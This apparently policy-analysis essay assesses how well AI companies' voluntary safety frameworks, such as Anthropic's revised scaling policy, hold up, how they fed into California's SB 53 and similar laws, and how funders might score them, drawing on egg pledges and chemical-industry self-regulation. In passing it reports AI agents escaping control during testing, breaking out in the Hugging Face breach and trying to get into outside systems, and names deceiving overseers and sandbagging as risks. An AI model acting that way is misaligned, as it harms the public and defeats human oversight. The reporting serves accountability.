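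Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet faced a choice between pausing alone and falling behind. Supporters of the change can say it was honest to act early. Critics can say Anthropic gave up the promise because of a prediction, and that a company willing to pause might have changed how competitors and governments acted. Williams and Freund take the collective action problem seriously but agree that a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. They doubt that a Risk Report admitting unacceptable risk would have the same effect.

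The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), concentrates on the broken promise, though he knows of hardly anyone who thinks Anthropic should pause only because it once said it would. Oliver Habryka, who had been sceptical of these policies since 2023, made much the same point in a comment Mowshowitz quotes. Habryka considers the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for having made the promise.

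Some of the evidence of reliance on the commitments comes from Anthropic's side. When a critic complained in 2023 that the RSP didn't make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear". He has since said that he was describing the conditions as they stood and never promised that they wouldn't change. His distinction is fair, but someone deciding whether to trust the company could easily have missed it.

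Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk at the University of Cambridge, argued that Anthropic and its staff had used the commitments to dismiss critics, to recruit people who cared about safety, and to make the case for voluntary promises when governments were more open to regulation. He suspected, but couldn't confirm, that the commitments had also helped to attract investors.

Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, accepted part of this. He said the RSP had played some role in recruitment, though less than the idea that Anthropic wouldn't push the frontier of AI. He thought the text of version 1.0 and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 had made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were. He called this poor judgement and included himself in the criticism. An employee has little to gain from such an admission, so it is better evidence than a critic's memory of a private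 conversation.

Thomas disagreed about regulation. He thought the voluntary commitments were meant to make conditional rules easier to pass, and he asked how they had made regulation less likely. Nobody in the exchange that Mowshowitz reproduces named a law that a government had dropped because of the RSP. The claim that policymakers relied on the promise is therefore plausible, but it has much less support than the claim about staff.

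Thomas also made the best case for seeing the change as a partial success. Precise thresholds set years in advance worked badly, and because companies had tried them voluntarily, governments learned this before writing them into law. In that sense, the commitments were useful as a test. But the advocates had presented them as protection as well as an experiment, and people who relied on that protection had no reason to expect that its failure would count as a useful result.

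He disclosed that staff could read early discussion of something like version 3.0 as far back as January 2025. Anthropic then issued versions 2.1 and 2.2, and version 2.2 still opened with the public commitment. The early discussion didn't mean the change had been decided, and Mowshowitz says the board approved it only shortly before its release. Even so, for about a year employees knew more than outsiders about how likely the promise was to last.

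Chris Painter of METR, who had helped frame the original idea, saw the change as a sign that methods for assessing risk weren't keeping up with AI. He liked the new emphasis on reporting, but worried that danger could now rise gradually without ever reaching a point that set off an alarm. A fixed threshold had at least been meant to provide such a point.

Williams and Freund, whose post gives their own views and not GovAI's, reacted negatively at first but became more positive. They think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it and invoke the escape clause, or drop it openly and add other measures. They prefer the last, partly because they had never thought a pause likely. Their main reservation is that Anthropic still sets its own goals and grades its own work. They suggest it could have promised minimum staffing for the Roadmap's goals, or board approval before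 releasing models above a certain capability.

Their comparison assumes that a pause would be long enough for Anthropic to lose its place at the frontier. The six-week delay of November 2026 suggests a less drastic option, in which a company promises a short, fixed delay when it crosses a threshold without the right safeguards. Amodei described the company's recent delays as costly, yet Anthropic chose another one, and its shares rose on the news (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). One day's trading is weak evidence of how much falling behind would hurt the company, and six weeks might be too short to fix a serious problem, but the company could clearly survive a delay of that length.

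Mowshowitz promised to say publicly that he had been wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period at an important cost. The November delay was costly by Anthropic's account, but it is debatable whether six weeks is an extended period. In a second post, he described version 3.0 as a plan of action rather than a set of commitments. The delay fits that description well, since Anthropic acted on its own judgement at the time.

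### What a funder can learn from a clause nobody tested

Anthropic's general promise to pause was in force for 889 days, or about two years and five months. In that time, Anthropic never reported a moment when it had to stop because its safeguards weren't ready. A year without such a moment was just as likely whether the company would have kept the promise or broken it, so a year like that should not make a funder more confident that the company would keep the promise.

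It is more useful to record when each clause came due and what the company did.

| Anthropic's commitment | When it came due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Apply ASL-3 filters against misuse | May 2025 | Anthropic applied them |
| Protect model weights against most sophisticated insiders | May 2025 | Anthropic removed the requirement eight days earlier |
| Define tests for the next safety level in advance | By May 2025 | Anthropic dropped the promise 52 days before activating ASL-3 |
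| Test every three months | Repeatedly, until October 2024 | Anthropic was three days late once, then extended the interval |
| Make a safety case when a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Possibly soon after February 2026 | Anthropic dropped the threshold but had published a similar report |
| Pause if safeguards aren't ready | Never, on the public record | Anthropic removed the general promise |

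The filters are a success, because Anthropic promised them 20 months in advance and put them in place when a model might need them. The pause clause may deserve some credit, since staff knew that missing safeguards could delay a launch. This shows that the promise had some effect while Anthropic could meet its requirements at a reasonable cost, but not what the company would have done if the safeguards had been late.

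Anthropic removed two of the other requirements within two months of their due dates. It may have done so to avoid complying, or because it noticed that they were badly written, since people read a rule most carefully when they are about to apply it. A funder can't easily tell which motive applied, but either way the requirements were no longer in force when they came due.

### Whether the right to revise is an answer

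Anthropic said from the start that it could amend the RSP, which is a good defence against the charge that it secretly broke a written rule. It published version 3.0, explained the change and admitted what it was giving up. Mowshowitz, one of its harshest critics, thanked it for saying so in advance. A policy for such a new technology also has to change. Anthropic now thinks, for example, that its first threshold for self-replication was too low to call for ASL-3 safeguards, and few people would want it to keep a threshold it believes is wrong.

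A company's right to revise its safety commitments makes them less valuable to anyone who needs to rely on them. If the company can remove a rule whenever it wants, the rule restrains it only to the extent that removing it would be embarrassing or difficult. Many people had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards but keep its general promise to stop, and the company did little to correct that impression.

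The procedure for revising a framework matters more than the right to revise it. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic must publish a new version no later than the day it takes effect, so it can loosen a commitment without advance public notice. Laws have begun to limit how companies revise their frameworks, but a company could also set a notice period voluntarily.

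Anthropic could have promised in 2023 that looser rules would take effect only six months after publication, while stricter ones could apply at once. The insider requirement and the promise to define the next level's tests would then still have been in force when the company activated ASL-3 in May 2025. The general promise to pause and the old threshold for AI research would have lasted until late August 2026. Anthropic could still have loosened its rules, but outsiders would have had six months to object while the old rules still bound the company.

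## How voluntary frameworks became legal duties

Companies can drop rules they write for themselves, which is one reason the advocates hoped governments would turn their idea into law. California Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, just over two years after Anthropic published the first framework. The law firm Goodwin (2025) describes it as the first frontier AI safety legislation in the United States. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

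### What the laws require

SB 53 places its main duties on companies that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September analysis for legislators, sets out what these companies must do.

| Question | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| Must the company publish a framework? | Yes, though it may redact trade secrets and security details if it describes what it removed |
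| Must it follow the framework? | Yes |
| Must it explain changes? | Yes, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change |
| Must it hire an auditor? | No, but the framework must describe how it uses outside assessors |
| What must it report? | Its risk assessments for each new model, by the day of release, and serious incidents within 15 days |
| What is the penalty? | Up to $1 million per violation |

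The framework must address catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident. That threshold is much lower than the one in Anthropic's first RSP, which was thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

The rule on changes does little to stop a company from loosening its framework just before releasing a model that would have broken it. The company could drop a requirement on Monday, release the model on Tuesday, and give its reasons almost a month later. It could not mislead anyone about its compliance in the meantime, but it would not have to wait for objections.

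Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The act closely follows California's approach by requiring large developers to publish a framework and keep to it. They must also report safety incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice of July 2025 offers one way to comply. A company that signs the Code's safety chapter agrees to write a framework, implement it and give it to the EU's AI Office, along with a record of how and why it changes. The public may see only a summary. The chapter also calls for independent outside evaluation of models, with exceptions.

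These developers must obey the AI Act whether or not they sign the voluntary Code. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation.

### How much came from the companies' frameworks

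The text of SB 53 is the best evidence that voluntary frameworks influenced the law. It requires a company's framework to describe how it incorporates "industry-consensus best practices", so the law refers to what companies already do. Most of the other required subjects also appear in METR's list of common elements. All twelve companies covered by that list had published their frameworks by the time of the Assembly analysis.

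| Element on METR's list | Companies with it, of 12 | Must an SB 53 framework address it? |
|---|---:|---|
| Safeguards when a model is deployed | 12 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 | Partly, since results are due with each new model |
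| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No, only a review of the risks before deployment |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | No |
| Tests that draw out a model's full abilities | 7 | Not by name |

California made the most common elements of companies' frameworks compulsory but left out the conditions for stopping. This is roughly consistent with legislators having started from existing company practice, but also with their having wanted a light law for other reasons.

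The committee traces SB 53 more immediately to a working group on frontier models, which Newsom convened after vetoing a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. SB 53 was meant to carry out the recommendations in the group's June 2025 report. The frameworks could have influenced the law through that group, the bill's sponsors or Anthropic, which supported SB 53. Drafts or correspondence showing that a clause came from a company's policy would be better evidence of that influence than similar wording.

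Some of SB 53 clearly didn't come from the frameworks' core idea. The law protects employees who report dangers and makes companies send the state confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. Encode Justice, the Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored it. A funder of METR's early work therefore has to share credit for the law with whoever paid for the campaign to pass it.

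Karnofsky judged in February 2026 that a requirement to have a policy like the RSP makes up a substantial part of the most promising regulation that has passed or come close to passing. But he didn't think any government had come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions. The Assembly committee similarly said that the bill prescribes no particular standards and simply requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

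In the current political climate, he expects governments to require mainly what companies already do. So he now puts less weight on companies agreeing that a demanding safety regime would be desirable in principle, and more on getting them to adopt safeguards that don't slow them down and that governments can then require one by one.

An early sign of this came in August 2026, when OpenAI proposed expanding California's requirements after the Hugging Face breach. Fortune (2026) quoted the head of a company that sells AI controls, who thought rivals might be less able to absorb the cost. OpenAI had already spent heavily on new security for training and testing its models, so it would lose less than its competitors if the state required everyone to do the same. The advocates' plan did not depend on companies having less selfish reasons than this to support a rule.

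### Whether pledges softened the law

Critics draw the opposite lesson from the same history. They argue that companies offered voluntary promises when governments were most open to regulation, and that lawmakers then settled for making companies keep promises they had chosen themselves. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh made the first of these points in the dispute over version 3.0 of Anthropic's RSP.

Legislators weakened several provisions of SB 53 through amendments. They removed a requirement for independent audits from 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and raised the revenue threshold for covered companies from $100 million to $500 million. An earlier version would have made companies publish risk assessments for models used only internally, but the amendments made those assessments confidential. Legislators also changed the required "safety and security protocols" to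 "frontier AI frameworks".

But the committee says legislators made these changes "to address opposition concerns". The opponents it lists are business groups, including the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, and three other trade associations wanted amendments. Ordinary lobbying can explain the weaker bill even if voluntary frameworks played no part. Anthropic's support for the bill is also evidence against the critics, because a company that wanted its promises to replace regulation would have had reason to oppose it. That evidence is slight, though, because the law required little that Anthropic wasn't already doing.

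The timing is also a problem for the critics' argument. The California legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, when Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had frameworks and sixteen companies had signed the Seoul commitments. The pledges did not stop legislators from voting for a stricter law, so any damage they did that year came from influencing the governor. A lobbying letter or a note from his office arguing that the companies' promises made the bill unnecessary would be strong evidence of that influence.

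A subtler version of the criticism is harder to dismiss. If governments find it easiest to require what companies already do, then weak company practice will produce weak law, and a weak law may use up the political will for a better one. Whether frameworks helped then depends on how much a weak law is worth. Suppose that without frameworks there would have been a 30% chance of a strong law, worth 100 units, and otherwise no law at all. With frameworks, suppose the chance of a strong law falls to 10%, but there is an 80% chance of a weak one worth *w* units. Frameworks come out ahead if

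0.1 × 100 + 0.8 × *w* > 0.3 × 100

which means *w* has to exceed 25. With these invented numbers, someone who thinks SB 53 is worth a third of a strong law should be glad of the frameworks, and someone who thinks it is worth a tenth should regret them.

The calculation also assumes that a weak law will stay weak, but California's experience gives some reason to doubt that. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that Newsom has since signed two more bills to strengthen AI safeguards and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for rogue agents. These measures followed the security incidents of 2026, so they are better evidence that accidents lead to regulation than that frameworks do.

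Karnofsky considered how Anthropic's decision to drop its general promise to pause could sway regulators either way. They might conclude that the companies' recommendations are empty talk, since the companies don't plan to follow them unilaterally. Or they might conclude that companies can't keep the risks low without regulation and that the transparency laws aren't enough. He thinks both conclusions are mostly true.

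### The allegation over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public test of SB 53 came less than six weeks after the law took effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without following its own Preparedness Framework. OpenAI had rated the model High in cybersecurity. For models with that rating, the framework called for extra safeguards to keep them from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding their abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI didn't appear to have put those safeguards in place.

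OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company called the framework's wording "ambiguous". OpenAI said the extra safeguards were necessary only if a model combined High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It had stated this reading in the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex. Its tests and its internal Safety Advisory Group had found that the model lacked such autonomy.

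The Midas Project replied that OpenAI could not be sure the new model fell short on autonomy, because an earlier, less capable OpenAI model had already led the world on tests of autonomous work. It also said that if the rule was unclear, the company should have clarified it before the release. The second reply is stronger, because anyone who relied on the published framework before the release had no way of knowing about the exception, whereas a benchmark ranking doesn't show how much autonomy the framework referred to. OpenAI admitted that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and was using substitute tests.

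Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Encode sponsored SB 53, so he has an interest in seeing it enforced, but readers can compare the texts themselves.

The ambiguity might help OpenAI more against a charge that it misstated its compliance than against a charge that it failed to comply. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about compliance, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. A company that misread its own unclear rule could try to use that exception. The duty to comply with the framework is separate, and a court applying it would have to decide what the rule meant.

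The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public action over the release seems to have followed. The lack of public action doesn't show that OpenAI complied, so it remains unclear whether legal backing makes frameworks more reliable.

### The lawsuits of November 2026

In a separate matter, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the July breach of Hugging Face and other incidents. His office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026) accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Bonta called the breach "the predictable result" of a culture that puts growth before safety, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

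The suit makes two claims, neither directly under SB 53, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). One uses the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and the other treats unsafe testing as a public nuisance. The state could still try to use a breach of SB 53 to show that a practice was unlawful.

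The older law carries a much smaller penalty, $2,500 per violation. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 of those incidents as one violation each, the penalty would be $200,000 for each defendant, a fifth of the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state probably cares more about its other demands, which are that the court order changes in how OpenAI works and make the company give up any profits from the alleged misconduct.

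SB 53, which legislators built around frameworks and catastrophes, fits poorly with the Hugging Face breach, the year's best-known failure of control. Its definition of a reportable incident may help explain why the state looked elsewhere. Legislators had narrowed some categories to cases that cause actual harm. A loss of control over a model counts only if it results in death or injury, and nobody has reported either in the breach. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can also count if the deception raises the risk of catastrophe, but not during a test designed to provoke that behaviour. OpenAI's agents broke out during a test of hacking, so lawyers could argue about whether the exception applies.

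OpenAI's published promises may still matter in this case, because the state claims the company's statements about safety and security were deceptive. According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the suit singles the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has since strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports. No court has ruled on the allegations.

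Four days earlier, a group of nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and two SpaceX companies under the same Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) lists attempts by AI agents to get into a university library, a government health database and other systems. SB 53 would have been less useful to these groups, because only the Attorney General can seek its penalties, although the law firm Steptoe notes that SB 53 also lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation.

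### A reason to promise less

The rule in the Codex dispute shows how legal liability can discourage precise wording. A company could promise to apply a named set of safeguards to every model it rates High in cybersecurity, or to apply the safeguards it considers appropriate. The second promise carries less legal risk because the company could hardly break it, whereas an official could check a release against the first.

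Suppose a framework has 20 precise promises and the company has a 5% chance of breaking each one in a given year. The company should expect one violation a year, with a maximum penalty of $1 million. If it rewrites 15 of the promises so vaguely that nobody can tell whether it has kept them, the expected number of violations falls to 0.25 a year and the maximum expected penalty to $250,000. Its compliance record will look better even though the company has not become safer.

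Saving $1 million matters little to a company this large, since it is at most 0.2% of the revenue that brings a developer under the law's main duties. Embarrassment and the cost of lawsuits are likely to matter more. A vague framework also has drawbacks, because outside trackers mark it down and the law still requires the company to describe its thresholds and safeguards. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project summarized the law as "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and change it as needed. A company can therefore openly remove an inconvenient promise and stay within the law.

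There is little evidence that companies have responded this way. xAI dropped its two numerical limits in a framework that took effect six months after SB 53 did, which fits the theory but has other possible explanations. Anthropic removed its general promise to pause less than two months after the law took effect. But Karnofsky had been pushing for that change since February 2025, seven months before Newsom signed the bill, so the law can't have been the source of the idea, though it could have affected the wording.

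A company can also keep its legal and voluntary commitments in separate documents. Anthropic published a compliance framework for SB 53 in December 2025 and kept the RSP as its voluntary policy. This lets it promise more in the RSP than it would want a court to enforce, which may make the policy more ambitious. But readers can't assume that a promise in the RSP has the force of law.

An evaluator could test the theory by using SaferAI's criteria to score each company's last framework from before January 2026 and its latest one. If precise promises became rarer in the frameworks the law covers but not in those of comparable developers not subject to it, the law would be the most likely cause. Legislators could reduce the incentive to avoid precise promises by setting minimum requirements for every framework, such as a stated threshold for each danger and a test for whether a model has crossed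 it.

### The White House accord

While California was making some of AI companies' promises enforceable, the federal government obtained a separate commitment that is not. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord on "super intelligence", his preferred term for AI. CBS News describes it as a joint commitment and statement of principles under which the companies will voluntarily maintain "robust internal controls". CBS News does not list Amazon or Microsoft, which both have frameworks, among the signatories.

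Trump opposes slowing AI development and signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws. The accord therefore fits the critics' argument better than the company frameworks do, because a government that resists regulation has accepted a voluntary pledge. But Trump opposed state laws before the accord, so the accord can't have caused his opposition.

Forbes reported that the accord also covers an external auditor and a board committee. Those two terms are the easiest to check, because an outsider can ask each company to name its auditor and committee members and can see whether they were in place before the accord. Judging the audit itself would raise the same problems of access and independence as a voluntary compliance review. No one can check the "robust" internal controls until someone defines them.

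The auditor could be the most important part of the voluntary pledge, because California dropped its own audit requirement in 2025. If the six companies appoint auditors who test their conduct against their published frameworks and report the results, the pledge will have led to audits that the law does not require.

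## How to score the milestone and what credit to give

Safety frameworks are only a few years old, and few of their commitments have come due. Food companies and chemical manufacturers have been making comparable public promises for much longer, so their records give an evaluator a rough idea of how often companies keep such promises and what makes them do it.

### Cage-free egg pledges

In a cage-free pledge, a food company promises that by a certain year it will buy eggs only from hens kept outside cages. Campaigners began asking for these pledges in the 1990s. According to Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice*, most of the pledges date from 2015 or later, and more than 1,000 were due in 2025.

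The main tracker of cage-free egg pledges comes from the Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of animal groups that also campaigns for the pledges. Its 2023 report found that companies had fulfilled 89% of the pledges due by 2022. *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* (Sarfas, 2025) gives a rate of 92% for pledges due by 2024. That figure covers 1,147 companies, according to Food Processing's *92% of Global Cage-Free Egg Commitments Fulfilled*.

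A funder could easily read too much into these rates. Each company counts equally, whether it is a small restaurant chain or a giant supermarket. When Betts announced the 92% figure, a reader pointed out that it would overstate progress if the companies that use the most eggs kept fewer of their pledges. The tracker also counts pledges fulfilled late, and according to Faunalytics, a pledge counts as fulfilled once the company itself announces that it has met it.

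The figure also stops just before the largest group of pledges came due. Suppose companies fulfilled only half of 1,000 pledges due in 2025. The combined rate would then fall to about 72%:

(0.92 × 1,147 + 0.5 × 1,000) ÷ 2,147 ≈ 0.72

Progress on cage-free pledges looks worse when measured in hens. In 2019 Saulius Šimčikas, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, estimated that the US cage-free flock would have to grow from about 67 million hens to between 210 and 270 million by 2026 for every company to keep its pledge. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA 2026) put the flock at about 149 million on 1 July 2026, which is more than double the 2019 figure but only 55% to 71% of what the pledges required. That total also includes hens whose eggs went to buyers who had made no pledge or were obeying state laws.

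Some of the shortfall comes from very large buyers. Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare* reports that Kroger, an American grocery chain, missed its 2025 deadline. The Humane League's *As Cage-Free Egg Supply Peaks, New Report Highlights Manufacturers Risking Brand Trust* (2026) reports that, among food manufacturers, Hershey, Danone and Campbell's met their pledges, but Land O'Lakes and Flowers Foods missed theirs and took the policies down.

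Unilever shows how a company can keep most of a promise where people are watching and drop the rest. In August 2025 the Open Wing Alliance praised its progress. By November 2026 Unilever was reporting 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America, but its latest figure for Asia and Oceania was 7%, and it had said it would end its worldwide commitment. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a campaign press release, lists nine other companies that had promised to go cage-free worldwide by 2025 but had not confirmed doing so in Asia. Sodexo had moved its deadline to as late as 2035 in some countries. Radisson said it would avoid "additional time-bound public targets" where it saw no clear way to meet them.

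### How evaluators discount an unkept pledge

Open Philanthropy had doubts early on about whether companies would keep their pledges. It noted that Marriott and Burger King had postponed pledges due in 2015 and 2017, that Disney and Hilton had only partly met theirs, and that some egg producers had stopped converting their barns because demand was weak.

Šimčikas built such doubts into his estimate of what the campaigns had achieved. He began with the number of hens the pledges covered and subtracted those that would have been cage-free anyway, which left 240 to 390 million. He then multiplied by a follow-through rate of 48% to 84% and by the number of years a kept pledge would make a difference, and divided by what the campaigns had cost. His follow-through rate was the share of the promised hens that would benefit, so a company that converted half its supply would count as half.

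The midpoints of his ranges for hens, follow-through and cost, with his average of 15 years, give a rough version of the calculation:

315 million hens × 0.66 × 15 years ÷ $60 million ≈ 52 hen-years per dollar

Without the discount for broken pledges, the answer would be 79. Šimčikas used ranges, and his result for all chicken campaigns together was 9 to 120 years of chicken life per dollar. He also assumed that campaigners would spend little more to make companies comply. If they had to spend as much again, the benefit per dollar would halve.

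The follow-through rate depends heavily on the promise. For pledges to improve the lives of chickens raised for meat, Šimčikas's range was 1% to 94%, with an average of 24%. Those pledges would probably cost companies more to keep, and he knew of nobody who was tracking progress. An evaluator who wants a starting estimate for AI companies therefore has to decide whether a given clause is more like the egg pledges or the meat pledges. A filter that uses a little extra computing power is probably more like the egg pledges. A long pause in training is more like the meat pledges, perhaps with an even lower follow-through rate.

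Egg pledges also differ from AI frameworks in ways that make any borrowed rate too generous. A company that buys 60% of its eggs cage-free has helped about 60% of the hens, but a developer that closes 60% of the routes for stealing a model may have prevented very few thefts, because a thief can use the others. A food company that is three years late delays the benefit to its hens, whereas a safeguard that is three years late could arrive after the disaster. And if eleven of twelve food companies keep their word, most of the hens are better off, but a single AI company that breaks its word could cause a catastrophe even if the other eleven keep theirs.

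An AI developer controls most of its own tests and filters, so it depends less on others to keep its commitments than a food company, which needs farmers to convert their barns. There are also so few frontier developers that a small team could follow every clause of every framework, which nobody could do for 2,500 egg pledges.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry's trade association started its Responsible Care programme in 1989, five years after the deadly chemical leak in Bhopal, India. Members promised to follow common codes of environmental and safety practice. Lenox (2004) says in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that the association was responding to the public's poor opinion of the industry. Nash found that trade associations had imposed such codes in industries that people distrusted or thought inherently unsafe. So a company's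 decision to join is weak evidence of how careful it is.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox used the programme to test two opposing predictions. Supporters of self-regulation expected members to pick up better habits from one another until those habits became normal. Critics expected companies to enjoy the reputation without doing the work, since nobody punished members for this at the time. Lenox told the Duke Chronicle that the sample covered 1,500 chemical companies (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). The researchers adjusted for each plant's size and type of product, because even a carefully managed large plant that makes dirty chemicals will pollute more than a small one that doesn't.

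The results supported the critics. King and Lenox concluded that opportunism can overcome the pressure to imitate peers, even in a powerful programme, and that effective self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit sanctions. A manager at Georgia-Pacific, a member company, told the newspaper that her firm still believed in the programme's goals. She may well have been sincere, which is one reason to measure results instead of asking members.

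Lenox names three ways in which such programmes go wrong, and each has a counterpart in AI:

- **Adverse selection:** the companies with the most to hide have the most reason to join.
- **Moral hazard:** a company makes less effort once membership protects its reputation.
- **Free riding:** companies that stay out benefit from the industry's better image without paying for it.

The association later made compliance and auditing mandatory, which the trade magazine Chemical Processing called "remarkable". In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation*, King writes that successful programmes discipline their members through campaigners or the threat of regulation, check compliance impartially (often through third parties), and give members a way to negotiate new rules. He adds that, according to a federal report, his research with Lenox directly helped Responsible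 Care improve.

If that is right, two academics who published an unwelcome finding did more for the programme than many of its members. But an audit requirement is only a rule, and to show that the audits reduced pollution, someone would have to compare the change in pollution from members' plants after the audits began with the change at plants outside the programme.

The chemical industry comparison is more useful for understanding incentives than for estimating numbers. Chemical plants release pollution every year, so researchers can measure gradual change, but the AI catastrophes that frameworks are meant to prevent may happen once or never. King and Lenox could compare 1,500 companies, while an evaluator of AI frameworks has about a dozen. Each AI company writes its own framework, and no trade association sets a common code or can expel a member. Findings about promises without sanctions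 apply most directly to the years before California's SB 53 took effect.

### A scoring rule

An evaluator can adapt Šimčikas's method to safety frameworks by estimating five quantities and multiplying them:

credit = share of the cause × strength of the text × adherence × chance of being in force × effect

The evaluator should score the milestone separately for each of the advocates' three goals: pushing companies to build safeguards, giving governments practices to require, and spreading knowledge of the risks. A framework can do well on one goal and badly on another, and a single score would hide that.

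The table gives an example, with illustrative values, for one clause that requires a company to have a safeguard ready before it releases a dangerous model. Advocates would get full credit if they were the only cause of a perfect clause that the company always followed and never removed.

| Factor | What the evaluator asks | Value | Product so far |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Share of the cause | How much of this clause would not exist without the advocates? | 0.3 | 0.3 |
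| Strength of the text | If the company did exactly what the clause says, how much of the possible benefit would follow? | 0.5 | 0.15 |
| Adherence | Given a clause this strong, how likely is the company to follow it? | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| In force when needed | Given all that, how likely is the clause to survive until a model triggers it? | 0.5 | 0.045 |

The advocates earn 4.5% of full credit before the evaluator considers the effect, so if a perfect safeguard would be worth 100 units of benefit, they get credit for 4.5. None of the four values is especially harsh. For example, a company that follows a clause 60% of the time would be about as reliable as Šimčikas expected food companies to be in keeping their pledges about eggs.

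### Why each factor depends on the ones before it

The product is correct only if each estimate assumes that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose a company's framework contains ten promises. The company always keeps the eight easy ones and keeps each of the two hard ones half the time. Its overall adherence is 90%, but the right figure for a hard promise is 50%.

The mistake can also make a score too low. Imagine that half of all companies are sincere and follow 90% of what they write, while the other half want only the publicity and follow 10%. Average adherence is 50%. Now suppose 80% of the sincere companies write strong clauses but only 20% of the others do. Among companies with strong clauses, four in five are sincere, and adherence is higher:

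0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

An evaluator who used 50% here would penalise the sincere companies for the behaviour of companies that the previous step had mostly filtered out. Strong clauses attract sincere companies but are harder to keep, and which effect is larger probably varies by clause.

### How much each estimate matters

The next table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others at their original values. The ranges are invented too, but they reflect how much reasonable people might disagree.

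| Factor | Low value | Score | High value | Score |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Share of the cause | 0.1 | 0.015 | 0.6 | 0.09 |
| Strength of the text | 0.25 | 0.023 | 0.75 | 0.068 |
| Adherence | 0.3 | 0.023 | 0.9 | 0.068 |
| In force when needed | 0.1 | 0.009 | 0.9 | 0.081 |
| All four together | | 0.0008 | | 0.36 |

Using the low value for every factor gives the advocates less than a thousandth of full credit, while using the high values gives them more than a third. A funder should therefore distrust any single number and look at which factor causes the disagreement. Here it is mostly durability, followed by the share of the cause. Evidence about how a company decides to revise its framework would narrow the range much more than another careful reading of the text.

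Because the factors multiply, an advocate gains most by improving the weakest one. Raising the share of the cause from 0.3 to 0.4 would increase the score by a third, but an advocate can do little about that after the fact. Raising the chance that the clause stays in force from 0.5 to 0.6 would increase the score by a fifth, and an advocate could work toward that by asking for a notice period.

### Results that outlast the clause

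A clause that is no longer in force can't stop a release, but it may already have produced results that don't depend on it. In that case, multiplying the score by durability would take away credit the advocates have earned.

Anthropic has used filters against biological weapons since May 2025. Deleting the requirement to use them tomorrow would not undo the protection they have already given. The evaluator should count that protection in full, then estimate separately how long the filters are likely to stay on.

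California's SB 53 remains law however often a company rewrites its own policy. A court could still strike it down, or Congress could preempt it, so the evaluator should estimate the law's chance of surviving separately. A company can't take back test results it has published, though they become less useful as newer models appear. At the other extreme, a promise to pause does almost nothing until the conditions for pausing are met, so all of its direct value depends on whether it is still in place then.

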